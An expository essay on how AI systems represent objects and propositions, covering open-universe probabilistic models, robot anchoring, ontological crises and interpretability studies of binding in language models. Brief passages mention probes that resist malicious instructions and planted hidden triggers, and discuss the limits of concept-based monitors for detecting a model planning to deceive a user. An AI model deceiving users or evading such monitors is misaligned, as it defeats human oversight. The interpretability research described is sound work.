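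The robot stores no number for a proposition such as "The robot is west of the goal", but it can calculate a credence in it. As on the possible-worlds account, the proposition is the set of states in which it is true, here squares 1 and 2, and the robot's credence in it is the total probability of those squares. That credence starts at 0.667 and falls to 0.55 and then 0.264. Four squares form 2⁴ = 16 sets, so the four stored numbers give the robot credences in 16 propositions, none of which has its own vehicle.

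Like Hintikka's agents, a system that uses this method is logically omniscient. It always assigns the same credence to sentences that are true in the same states, and it never assigns a proposition a higher credence than anything that proposition entails.

### Objects that nobody has listed

In the corridor, a designer has listed the squares and decided which one "square 3" stands for. The designer could also include the locations of movable objects, such as mug 1 and mug 2, in every state, but a household robot starts work in a kitchen that nobody has inventoried. Suppose it sees a red mug on the table in the morning and a red mug in the sink in the evening. If they are the same mug, the table is now clear, but if they are different mugs, the first may still be on the table. Having entries for mug 1 and mug 2 doesn't resolve this, because the robot doesn't know which entry each sighting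 belongs to or whether two is the right number of entries. It could have a precise credence that mug 1 is in the sink even if nothing determines which mug "mug 1" refers to.

*Unifying Logic and Probability* (Stuart Russell, 2015) identifies two assumptions that avoid the problem in systems with a fixed list of objects. The *unique names assumption* is that different names refer to different objects, and the *domain closure assumption* is that only named objects exist. Suppose a system knows only that William's father is Bill and that Junior's father is Bill. Under both assumptions, Bill has exactly two children. Without them, he has at least one, since William and Junior may be the same person and Bill may have other children the system has no names for. Models that drop these assumptions are called open-universe models.

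For example, a robot might see a red mug twice and need to work out how likely it is that both sightings were of the same mug. The room contains one or two mugs, with equal probability. Each mug has a one-in-ten chance of being red, regardless of the other's colour. Each sighting is of a mug picked at random from those in the room, and the robot's camera always gets the colour right.

If there is only one mug, both sightings must be of it. If there are two, the second sighting has an even chance of being of the same mug as the first. So before the robot takes colour into account, the probability that it has seen the same mug twice is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The probability that both sightings are red is 0.1 if they are of the same mug and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if they are of different mugs.

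| Possibility | Probability before colour | Probability of two red sightings | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mug in the room | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.645 |
| Two mugs, one seen twice | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.0250 | 0.323 |
| Two mugs, each seen once | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.032 |

The products add up to 0.0775, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability that both sightings were of the same mug is (0.05 + 0.025) ÷ 0.0775, or about 0.97. The probability that the room contains only one mug has also risen, from 0.5 to about 0.65. Two red sightings are strong evidence of the same mug because red mugs are rare. If neither sighting had been red, the probability that both were of the same mug would have risen only to 0.77. If one had been red and the other not, the robot could have been certain that there were two mugs.

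### Identity uncertainty and BLOG

The same problem arises with scientific references. Authors abbreviate and misspell them, so a program that collects references has to work out which ones are to the same paper. In 2002, the database Citeseer listed more than 100 different AI textbooks by Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig, drawn from about 1,000 citations. Pasula, Marthi and colleagues, in *Identity Uncertainty and Citation Matching*, dealt with this by changing what counts as a possible world. In their model, a world specifies how many papers exist and which citations refer to the same one, as well as the properties of each paper. Before the program looks at any text, the probability that k citations refer to m papers in one particular way, when n papers exist, is:

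n! ÷ (n − m)! × 1 ÷ nᵏ

With two sightings and two mugs, this gives 2 × ¼ = ½ for seeing the same mug twice, as in the example.

There are far too many ways to group several hundred citations for a program to check them all. The program therefore starts with one grouping and repeatedly tries splitting a group or merging two. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes it spend more time on more probable groupings. *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures* (Milch and Russell, 2006), a later paper on this kind of search, reports that the program recovered between 93% and 97% of the true groups exactly. A simpler method that compared words and phrases recovered 79% on one of the four sets of citations.

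When several citations of Russell and Norvig's textbook contained the same unlikely errors, the program wrongly assigned them to a separate book. The errors matched because authors had copied the citation from one another's reference lists, which the model didn't allow for. A garbled citation still refers to the textbook because the chain of copying leads back to it, but the program could use only the wording. Pasula and colleagues suggested adding a record of which citation each one was copied from.

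Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005), in *BLOG*, turned this approach into a general language for describing worlds with unknown objects. A BLOG model consists of *number statements*, which give probabilities for how many objects of each type exist, and *dependency statements*, which give probabilities for their properties and relations. In slightly simplified notation, the mug example is:

- #Mug ~ Uniform{1, 2}
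- Red(m) ~ Bernoulli(0.1)
- MugSeen(s) ~ Uniform(Mug)

The first line is the number statement. The others give each mug m a 0.1 chance of being red and pick a mug at random for each sighting s. The query is the probability that MugSeen(1) = MugSeen(2), given the evidence that the mug in each sighting was red.

Even small models of this kind cover a great many possible worlds. One of Russell's examples has one to three earthquake regions with up to four houses in each. It records whether each region has an earthquake and whether each house has a burglary and a ringing alarm, which makes 317,680,374 possible worlds. Other models have infinitely many, so programs search over partial descriptions that leave out anything irrelevant to the question. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) instead adds a limited number of generic names to those already in the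 knowledge base, to stand for unnamed objects.

These models estimate whether two sightings are of the same object, but not which object it is. BLOG numbers the objects in each world, so a world with two mugs contains (Mug, 1) and (Mug, 2). The numbers only distinguish the objects from each other, and Milch and Russell's search program ignores differences in how interchangeable objects are numbered. A robot in an identical room next door would reach the same probability of 0.97 about different mugs.

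An open-universe model can be about particular things when its data come from them. The program NET-VISA identifies earthquakes and explosions in data from the network that monitors the nuclear test ban. Nine in ten of the network's detections are false alarms. Russell reports that, for 2009, NET-VISA missed 11.1% of events with magnitudes between 3 and 4, compared with 27.4% for the United Nations' automated bulletin. It placed North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013 within 0.75 kilometres of the tunnel entrance. The program had no name for this explosion in advance, and its record is presumably about the explosion because the seismic waves came from it.

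### Keeping hold of an object

The designer of a BLOG model supplies the sightings, but a robot driving around must extract them from camera images and keep track of which object each one shows. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, named this task *anchoring*, which means creating and maintaining the correspondence between a symbol and the sensor data from the physical object it refers to. They divided it into finding an object for a symbol, tracking the object, and reacquiring it after losing it.

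A robot can use an *anchor* to link a symbol to a physical object. Coradeschi and Loutfi's *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring* describes a version with three parts: a symbol such as "cup-22", the latest sensor data from the object, and the best current estimate of the object's properties. Anchoring can start from either sensor data or a symbol. When the camera picks up something that matches no existing anchor, the robot creates one with an arbitrary name. When a user asks for cup-22 and describes it, the robot looks for an anchor or a piece of sensor data that fits the description.

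Coradeschi and Loutfi's robot patrols corridors with a camera and an electronic nose, looking for garbage cans. It sees two cans, creates the anchors Gar-1 and Gar-2, and drives up to each can to record its smell. Later, new camera data for the first can has a different label, Gar-27, but the robot links the data to the existing anchor and so keeps the smell. Then somebody adds a third can and removes it. Each time the robot fails to see that can where it expects to, it lowers the anchor's "life", a number, and deletes the anchor when this runs out. Coradeschi and Loutfi admit that it isn't clear when a robot should give up on an object. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith would require much more than this before saying that the robot registers an object at all.

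An anchor that starts from a camera image nearly meets Kaplan's requirement that a way of thinking of an object must come from the object itself. A symbol that starts with only a description is more like "whoever took the key", until the robot finds something that fits. Even then, the robot can link the symbol to the wrong object. If someone swaps two green cans while the robot is in another corridor, and the robot identifies them by colour, size and position, it will attribute the first can's smell to the second. Its record then combines information from both cans, and it isn't obvious which can the record is about.

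### Robots with language models

Most systems for robots that can't see everything now follow one of two strategies. Some designers train a neural network to choose actions directly from everything the robot has observed so far. No part of such a network is designated as the record of a particular mug, so researchers would need probes and interventions to find out whether the network has such a record. Other designers still give the robot an explicit belief state, but try to make it work without a fixed list of objects. Srivastava, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs*, extended planning over belief states to unknown objects, so that a robot could see something new and pick it up. In *Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization* (2018), the robot also receives statements about objects, which stand in for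 what a person might tell it, and treats them as probably but not certainly true.

In newer systems, a language model supplies the possibilities that a designer used to list. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) plans household tasks with vague instructions, hidden objects and object types that weren't specified in advance. A language model generates a tree of hypotheses, which the system combines with Bayesian updates as observations come in. The initial belief state therefore depends on the language model's hypotheses about what is plausible in a home, which makes it easier to include objects that no programmer thought of. Whether the language model itself has credences, and how to measure them, is a separate question. A hypothesis about a mug in the cupboard isn't yet about any particular mug, so the robot still has to open the cupboard and link the hypothesis to what it sees.

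### Replacing the whole model

An open-universe model can accommodate another mug only because its designer included mugs among the types of thing that might exist. A system may discover that the types themselves are wrong. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. The designer could instead define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people want the agent to change the world, and the readings are only a proxy for those changes.

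His solution is a mapping φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. The agent values a new state by translating it into old states and looking up how much it valued those. The translation can be uncertain, so φ may spread one new state over several old ones. A companion mapping, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, runs from old states to new. The agent chooses both mappings to minimize this sum:

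Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action x, A contains the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state, and D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term is small if the agent can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating into the old model, predicting there and translating back. The second is small if the agent expects the same sensor readings in a state as in its translation. The remaining terms apply the same tests in the other direction.

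De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best mapping from ten runs of a simple search was:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
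| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about ½ each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which seems correct. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models.

The mapping preserves, as far as the two models allow, how actions lead from one state to another and which sensor readings each state produces. It doesn't preserve every proposition. In the old model, "I am in the third place" was a set containing one state. In the new model, it is false at places 1, 2 and 5, true at place 4 and about half true at place 3, the middle of the corridor. An agent that is certain it is at place 3 still gets a credence of about 0.5 in the old proposition, because that proposition has no exact counterpart in the new model.

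De Blanc's method preserves reference even less reliably. Suppose both models distinguish a state in which the left mug is Ana's from one in which the right mug is Ana's, but no action or sensor reading would ever reveal which is the case. The method deliberately ignores how states are labelled, so a mapping that swaps the two states fits as well as the correct one. After the change of model, an agent whose goal was to wash Ana's mug could end up with the goal of washing the other one. Reference to the right end of the corridor survives because the agent can see when it is there, and de Blanc assumes that its sensors and motors stay the same. If the old model's states were about that corridor and not an identical one elsewhere, the agent's continuing connection to it through those sensors and motors, not the mapping, keeps the new model's states about it too.

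## How a neural network records which object has which property

"The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" use the same words and concepts, but one can be true while the other is false. A logical database distinguishes them by the order of the names, as treated(doctor, lawyer) or treated(lawyer, doctor). A probabilistic planner can distinguish them because its designer has defined a separate state for each. In a neural network, no designer has specified which part represents the person who does the treating. If the network recorded only that *doctor*, *lawyer* and *treating* had appeared, it would be in the same state after either sentence.

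*Binding* means recording who did what, or which object has which property. The *binding problem* is how a network can do this. Russell faced a version of it when he tried to explain the order of the terms in a judgement. The problem also arises for simple descriptions, since a green square and a blue circle involve the same four concepts as a blue square and a green circle.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

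In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this problem to argue against connectionism, the view that neural networks can explain how the mind works. They pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this feature of thought *systematicity* and explained it by supposing that thoughts have parts that can be rearranged, as sentences do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

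1. Either a network's representations have parts that can be rearranged, and its processing depends on those parts, or not.
2. If not, nothing about the network guarantees systematicity. A designer could just as easily build a network that represents John loving Mary but can't represent Mary loving John.
3. If so, the network is a symbol system built out of neuron-like units. It may show how a brain runs symbols, but it isn't a new theory of thinking.
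4. So connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or offers no alternative to symbols.

The third step is a problem for connectionist psychologists, but not for someone who wants to know whether a machine represents propositions, because a network that implemented symbols would have contents with separable parts. It was still unclear whether networks have such parts, and what they would look like in a list of numbers.

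### Smolensky's tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed one answer in 1990. Each word has a vector, called a *filler*, and each part that a word can play in a sentence has another vector, called a *role*. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the one by every number in the other. The result is their *tensor product*. The network then adds up the products for the whole sentence. Here is an example with made-up vectors:

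- doctor = (1, 2)
- lawyer = (3, 1)
- the person treating = (1, 1)
- the person receiving treatment = (1, −1)

Binding the doctor to the first role gives (1 × 1, 1 × 1, 2 × 1, 2 × 1) = (1, 1, 2, 2). Binding the lawyer to the second role gives (3, −3, 1, −1). Their sum represents the first sentence, and swapping the roles gives the representation of the second sentence.

| Sentence | Sum of the two word vectors | Sum of the tensor products |
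|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | (4, 3) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | (4, 3) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The tensor products preserve the difference between the sentences, which adding the word vectors alone would lose. To find out who did the treating in the first sentence, the network multiplies 4 and −2 by the role's two numbers, 1 and 1, adds the results and halves the total, which gives 1. The same steps turn 3 and 1 into 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for the doctor. The network recovers this vector exactly because the two role vectors are at right angles.

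One drawback is size. If each word has 10,000 numbers and each role has ten, a sentence takes up 100,000 numbers, and a sentence inside another sentence takes up ten times as many. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin also objected that the parts aren't there. The doctor's vector does not appear among the four numbers in the example, so they argued that it cannot cause the network to do anything. Researchers can now test claims of this kind by changing the supposed part and observing the effect.

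### Beakers and boxes

Li and colleagues ran such a test in a second miniature world, alongside the game with the key and the chest. Each text in their Alchemy dataset lists the contents of some beakers (e.g. "the first beaker has 2 green"), then gives instructions for draining, pouring and mixing. They tested whether a probe could read the final contents of each beaker from the activations of BART or T5.

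The probe correctly identified the contents of 75.0% of beakers with BART and 75.5% with T5. Assuming that a beaker's contents had not changed gave the right answer 62.7% of the time. The probe identified the contents of every beaker correctly in only 7.6% of cases with BART and 14.3% with T5.

The models seem to have kept the beakers apart by storing each one's state at the words that first described it. The probe read a beaker's final contents most easily at those words, especially the colour word. At the words for a different beaker, it barely beat a guess that ignored the text. The separation was much weaker in the game with the key and the chest, where reading an object's state from mentions of another object lowered accuracy by only one to three percentage points.

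For the intervention, Li and colleagues used two texts that began alike. The last instruction emptied the first beaker in the first text and the second beaker in the second. They then replaced the first text's activations for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. Neither text had left both beakers empty, but if each description carries its own beaker's state, the combined activations should represent two empty beakers. After the replacement, BART wrote instructions that fit two empty beakers 57.7% of the time, compared with 20.4% before. For T5, the figure rose from 37.9% to 75.4%. So one part of the state can be replaced on its own, and the text the model writes changes to match, though far from perfectly. Researchers have also looked for such states in other networks, including Othello-GPT, which was trained on Othello moves.

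BART and T5 process the whole text before generating any output, so the vectors for a beaker's first description can reflect what happens to it later. In most current chatbots, each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so later events can't change the vectors for an early description. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports probes of one such model, Llama-3.1-70B, on texts about objects in seven boxes. The probes found no consistent record of all the boxes in the residual stream at the final token. Such a model may look up the relevant information when asked a question instead of keeping a running inventory.

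### Binding IDs

To look something up, the model still has to connect the words that belong together. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies this with short texts, such as one that says Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked where Bob lives, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and then produce "Bangkok".

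They proposed that the model labels each pair with a *binding ID*, somewhat as a cloakroom gives a coat and its owner matching tickets:

1. The model assigns one ID to the first pair and another to the second, whoever and whatever the pairs consist of.
2. At each name, it adds a vector for the pair's ID to the vector for the name.
3. At each country, it adds a vector for the same ID to the vector for the country.
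4. When a question mentions Bob, it looks for the country whose ID matches Bob's.

Each ID has one vector for names (n₁ or n₂) and another for countries (c₁ or c₂). Step 4 pairs n₁ with c₁ and n₂ with c₂.

| Word | Normal vector | After swapping the countries' IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice + n₁ | Alice + n₁ |
| France | France + c₁ | France + c₂ |
| Bob | Bob + n₂ | Bob + n₂ |
| Thailand | Thailand + c₂ | Thailand + c₁ |

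If the proposal is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, although the text is unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt couldn't observe c₁ and c₂ separately but could estimate their difference. They averaged the activations at the first country over 500 samples, did the same for the second country, and subtracted one average from the other, so that the particular countries cancelled out. Adding this difference to the vector for France and subtracting it from the vector for Thailand makes the swap.

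The experiment used a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights. Swapping the countries' IDs reduced the model's accuracy, measured against the text, from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Swapping the names' IDs had nearly the same effect. Swapping both made Alice's ID match France's again, and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses these particular vectors, since other disturbances of the same size barely changed its accuracy.

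The vectors also worked outside the task they came from. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs in a task with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy. IDs from the same task gave 88%, those from a task about coloured shapes 71%, and those from short biographies only 47%. The researchers found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, and it worked more reliably in larger models. However, they also found a question-answering task in which the model binds items directly, without IDs.

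With binding IDs, the model adds vectors instead of multiplying them, so they don't grow as they do with tensor products. This works because a transformer has a separate vector for every token, whereas Smolensky packed a whole sentence into one. But an ID only marks that two words belong together, not whether Alice lives in France, comes from France or hates France. It also wouldn't be enough to distinguish the roles of the doctor and the lawyer, who belong to the same event but do different things in it.

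Feng and Steinhardt say that a model "believes" a text when the model's answers agree with it. They say they use the word as shorthand, without claiming that models have beliefs as people do.

### From bound words to propositions

If a researcher can read the words and also which of them belong together, she can write down a proposition without asking the model anything. This is the idea behind Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Suppose the text says that Greg lives in Italy and Laura lives in Peru. The method works as follows:

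1. A probe for names goes through the activations at each token and finds Greg and Laura.
2. A probe for countries finds Italy and Peru.
3. A third component compares each country with each name inside a *binding subspace*, a small set of directions in which words that belong together have similar activations. Italy is more similar to Greg than to Laura.
4. The program writes LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Laura, Peru).

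A single probe for the whole proposition would need training examples for every combination of name and country. With a hundred names and a hundred countries, this method uses one probe for names and one for countries, each with a hundred categories, and the binding step covers all 10,000 combinations. The output has separable parts in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. They remained largely right when a malicious instruction in the text, a hidden trigger planted in training or a gender stereotype led the model itself to give wrong answers. In one text used to test for gender stereotypes, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada. The text also says that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. A model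 may still treat the CEO as male, even though its activations connect the CEO with "female".

The method is weakest at identifying the relation between a person and a property. The researchers worked in a closed world with a fixed list of predicates and properties, where a country is always somewhere a person lives, so once the method has matched Greg with Italy, LivesIn is the only candidate. In ordinary text, Greg might have left Italy or never have been there, and a probe for countries and a measure of similarity would not reveal this.

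### Three ways to look up an answer

Experiments with two or three pairs don't show how models handle longer lists. Other researchers had concluded that models find a bound word by its place in the order. For example, if the question mentions pie, and pie was in the second clause, the model answers with the name in the second clause. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this *positional* mechanism works well only near the beginning and end of a list, and that models combine it with two others.

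To separate them, they ran a model on two texts and moved the activations at the last token from the second run into the first. In their example, the first text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. What the model answers in the first text after the transfer shows what kind of information the activations carried:

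| Mechanism | What it transfers | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second clause" | jam |
| Lexical | "whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | "the word *pie*" | pie |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism, which points straight at the answer, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea. When asked who loves tea, the model therefore cannot search for a name marked with tea, and must first get a pointer to "Tim" in some other way. The transferred activations might have contained the answer itself, "pie", rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this in a further experiment and report that the activations did contain a pointer.

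The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. When a Gemma model read lists of 20 clauses, position determined its answers about the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of its answers about the middle. Many of the remaining answers were mistakenly taken from a neighbouring clause. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the model's next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

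The networks don't fit neatly on either horn of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. They have parts that researchers can exchange, but these errors show that their retrieval is approximate and depends on the order. A database that stores loves(Ann, ale), by contrast, finds it equally well anywhere in the list and doesn't tend to return the entry next to it.

### A grid of objects and relations

Someone's birthplace and present home are both cities, so a model that reads about both must record the relation as well as the person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, looked for such a record in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One of their texts says that Sean hails from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Each city has two numbers, one for the order in which the person appears and one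 for the order in which the relation appears:

| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Person 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

A simple linear method could read both numbers from the activations at the city names. It worked best in the middle layers and needed only two to five directions. Plotted along the best two directions, the activations for the cities formed a grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other.

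Dai and colleagues tested whether the models use the grid by asking a question in the form "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?". On their account, the model gets relation 2 from "Perm" and person 2 from "Jose", then retrieves Berlin from cell (2, 2). They moved the activation for "Perm" in the question one step along the relation direction. As predicted, this lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell. Distorting activations within the grid's directions also reduced accuracy, while distorting them in random directions had little or no effect.

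The grid reflects meaning as well as counting. When two relations had similar meanings, such as working as a writer and serving as a doctor, the activations for their cells were close together. When the researchers tried the method on the nurse and the CEO, it linked "female" and "male" to the right person 95% of the time when the correct pairing matched the stereotype and 94% when it didn't. Both figures are higher than the mean accuracies Feng and colleagues reported for propositional probes.

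A grid of this kind avoids the main weakness of propositional probes because it has a place for the relation. But the number 2 means "lives in" only in this text, since the numbering depends on the order in which a text introduces the relations. A reader of the activations still has to work out which relation the number stands for. Nearly all the texts were artificial, and on a dataset of real documents, the researchers could find the grid only where the documents resembled their own training examples.

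### How binding develops in training

No programmer designed binding IDs, so they must arise during training. Possible causes include the transformer architecture, whose layers compare tokens with one another, and the training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch and varied both the architecture and the data.

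In one task, the network received sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall". The actual tokens were arbitrary, and the pairings were new each time. After training, Li and Webb swapped the binding IDs and counted how often the answer switched to the other attribute. This *flip rate* was 100% when every token could be either a name or an attribute, and 44% when each token was always one or the other. It was 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and at or near 100% with larger vocabularies.

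Their other task required the network to continue a pattern, ABA or ABB, with new tokens. The flip rate here measured whether the network had an internal marker for the pattern, independent of the tokens. It was close to zero after training on 200 examples and 100% after training on 100,000. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens solved the task, presumably by a statistical shortcut, but their flip rate was only 5%. The rate was 95% when there were ten patterns to learn instead of two. Continuing to train the small-vocabulary networks long after they had mastered the task also raised the rate sharply.

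The architecture made much less difference. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols, and finally replaced it with a plain network that has no attention mechanism. This network also reached 100% on both tasks, although it needed about twice as much training on the pattern task.

These results bear on the second step of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The two were right that a network's basic design doesn't guarantee systematicity, since the same design learned reusable parts from varied data and shortcuts from repetitive data. But systematicity doesn't have to come from the design if varied data reliably produces it. It is less certain that this explains binding in large language models, because the networks in these experiments were small, each learned a single task, and they developed only some of the mechanisms found in large models.

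### Who did what in the verbalizable workspace

The methods described so far require someone to decide in advance what to look for, such as names and countries. A tool that listed whatever a model was currently representing would be more useful for monitoring. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced such a tool, the J-lens. For every token in the vocabulary, it finds a direction in the residual stream that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token later. The researchers calculated these directions by measuring how small changes in a middle layer affect the last layer, averaging over many texts, and combining the result with the step that turns the last layer into scores for tokens. They can then describe any activation as a mixture of a few of these directions and read off the corresponding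 tokens.

The *J-space* is the part of the activation that such a mixture captures. It makes up only 6–7% of the variation in the activations, but swapping one concept for another inside it decisively changes what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues compare it to the *global workspace*, a neuroscientific theory of how some of the brain's contents become available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes these contents in people as the ones they can put into words, control and use in deliberate reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the J-space occupies a band of intermediate layers.

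The J-lens yields a list of words but doesn't show how they fit together, and Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the workspace binds them. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Bag of Concepts?* on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. They wrote sentences in groups of four, one for each combination of whether a person acts or is acted on and whether that person comes first or second. "The lawyer was treated by the doctor", for example, puts the person who acts second, so word order alone doesn't reveal who did what. The full set had 2,400 sentences about doctors and nurses, teachers and students, and drivers and passengers.

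A probe then had to tell whether a given person was the one acting. It used either the whole residual stream or some part of it. The J-space contains far fewer dimensions than the whole stream, which could by itself make a probe do worse, so the researchers also tried random directions of the same number. These were the results at the last token of the sentence, where guessing gives 50%:

| Source of the activations | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
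|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Removing the J-space hardly affected the probe, and the J-space alone was slightly less informative than random directions. Dawlah and colleagues also tried a probe that multiplies pairs of numbers, in case the J-space holds roles in a form that a linear probe misses. With this probe, the J-space did no better relative to random directions.

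The high scores are for pairs of people that the probe had already seen in training. On new pairs, the same kind of probe at the last token scored only 28% with the whole stream, well below chance, which the researchers attribute to their probing setup. At the token for the person, it scored 59% to 64% on new pairs with the whole stream and 51% to 52% with the J-space. The whole stream therefore contains some general information about who acts, but much of what the probe used at the last token was probably specific to doctors and nurses, or to teachers and students. The most active words in the J-space were often grammatical ones, such as "noun", "verb" and "passive", so the models may have been treating the sentences partly as language exercises.

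The researchers next pushed activations along a direction associated with acting. In Gemma-3-12B, this made the model more or less likely to name the person as the one who acted, depending on which way they pushed, while a random push had almost no effect. But if the push changed who fills which role, its effect should depend on who acted in the sentence. The difference they found was no larger than when they pushed the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. This negative result is weak, because their edits may have been too weak to reveal a difference. When they checked their editing method by trying to exchange one person for another in the J-space, the probabilities barely changed in any of the three models.

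Finally, they deleted the ten most active J-space directions at one token and measured how much more this hurt answers about who acted than answers to recall questions, which asked which of the two people matched a clue about a profession. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, deleting the directions at the token for the person cut accuracy on questions about who acted from 99% to 74%. The margin by which the model preferred the right answer shrank by 27.5 percentage points more on these questions than on the recall questions. When they deleted random directions instead, the difference was 0.6 points. Two other versions of the lens gave similar results. Deleting the directions at the last token had no effect.

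Qwen3.6-27B showed hardly any specific damage. Gemma-3-12B's results are harder to interpret. Deletion at the person's token also cut its accuracy, from 88% to 74%, but its answers to the recall questions got worse too, and the two kinds of question were not equally difficult to begin with. Dawlah and colleagues count it as a model without binding-specific damage, but the test at that token is better described as inconclusive. Gemma-3-27B-IT is the only one of the three that was tuned to follow instructions, and it is larger than the other Gemma model, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference matters. The result is compatible with the probe's failure, because a model may need its J-space to work out who did what even if the answer cannot be read there.

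A list of active concepts is therefore poor evidence for any particular proposition. If a monitor reports *model*, *user*, *plan* and *deceive*, the model may be planning to deceive the user or may suspect the user of planning to deceive it. Chalmers's example of *kill* and *humans* is ambiguous in the same way, and a log of a system's thoughts would have to resolve the ambiguity. A monitor could take its concepts from the J-lens and look for their bindings in the rest of the residual stream, much as propositional probes do for names and countries. But its probes would have to work for unfamiliar people and relations. A probe whose accuracy drops to about 60% when a driver and passenger replace the doctor and nurse isn't yet reliable enough to identify who is deceiving whom.

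## Facts stored in a network's weights

The binding experiments concerned facts that a model had just read. A model can also answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without reading it first, because training has stored the information in its weights. Such stored information is the nearest thing a language model has to a lasting belief. A person who believes that the tower is in Paris can use the belief in any wording and in either direction. She can say which city the tower is in, name the tower when asked for a famous landmark in Paris, and work out that a visitor will need euros. A model might have one record about the tower that serves all these purposes, or it might have separate associations, each tied to a particular name and word order.

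### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a model stores a single fact. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights. Their method, *causal tracing*, compares three kinds of run on one sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the correct continuation is "Seattle".

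1. In the clean run, the researchers let the model process the sentence normally and save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried much of the missing information.

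They repeated the third step across the tokens and layers for 1,000 facts. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

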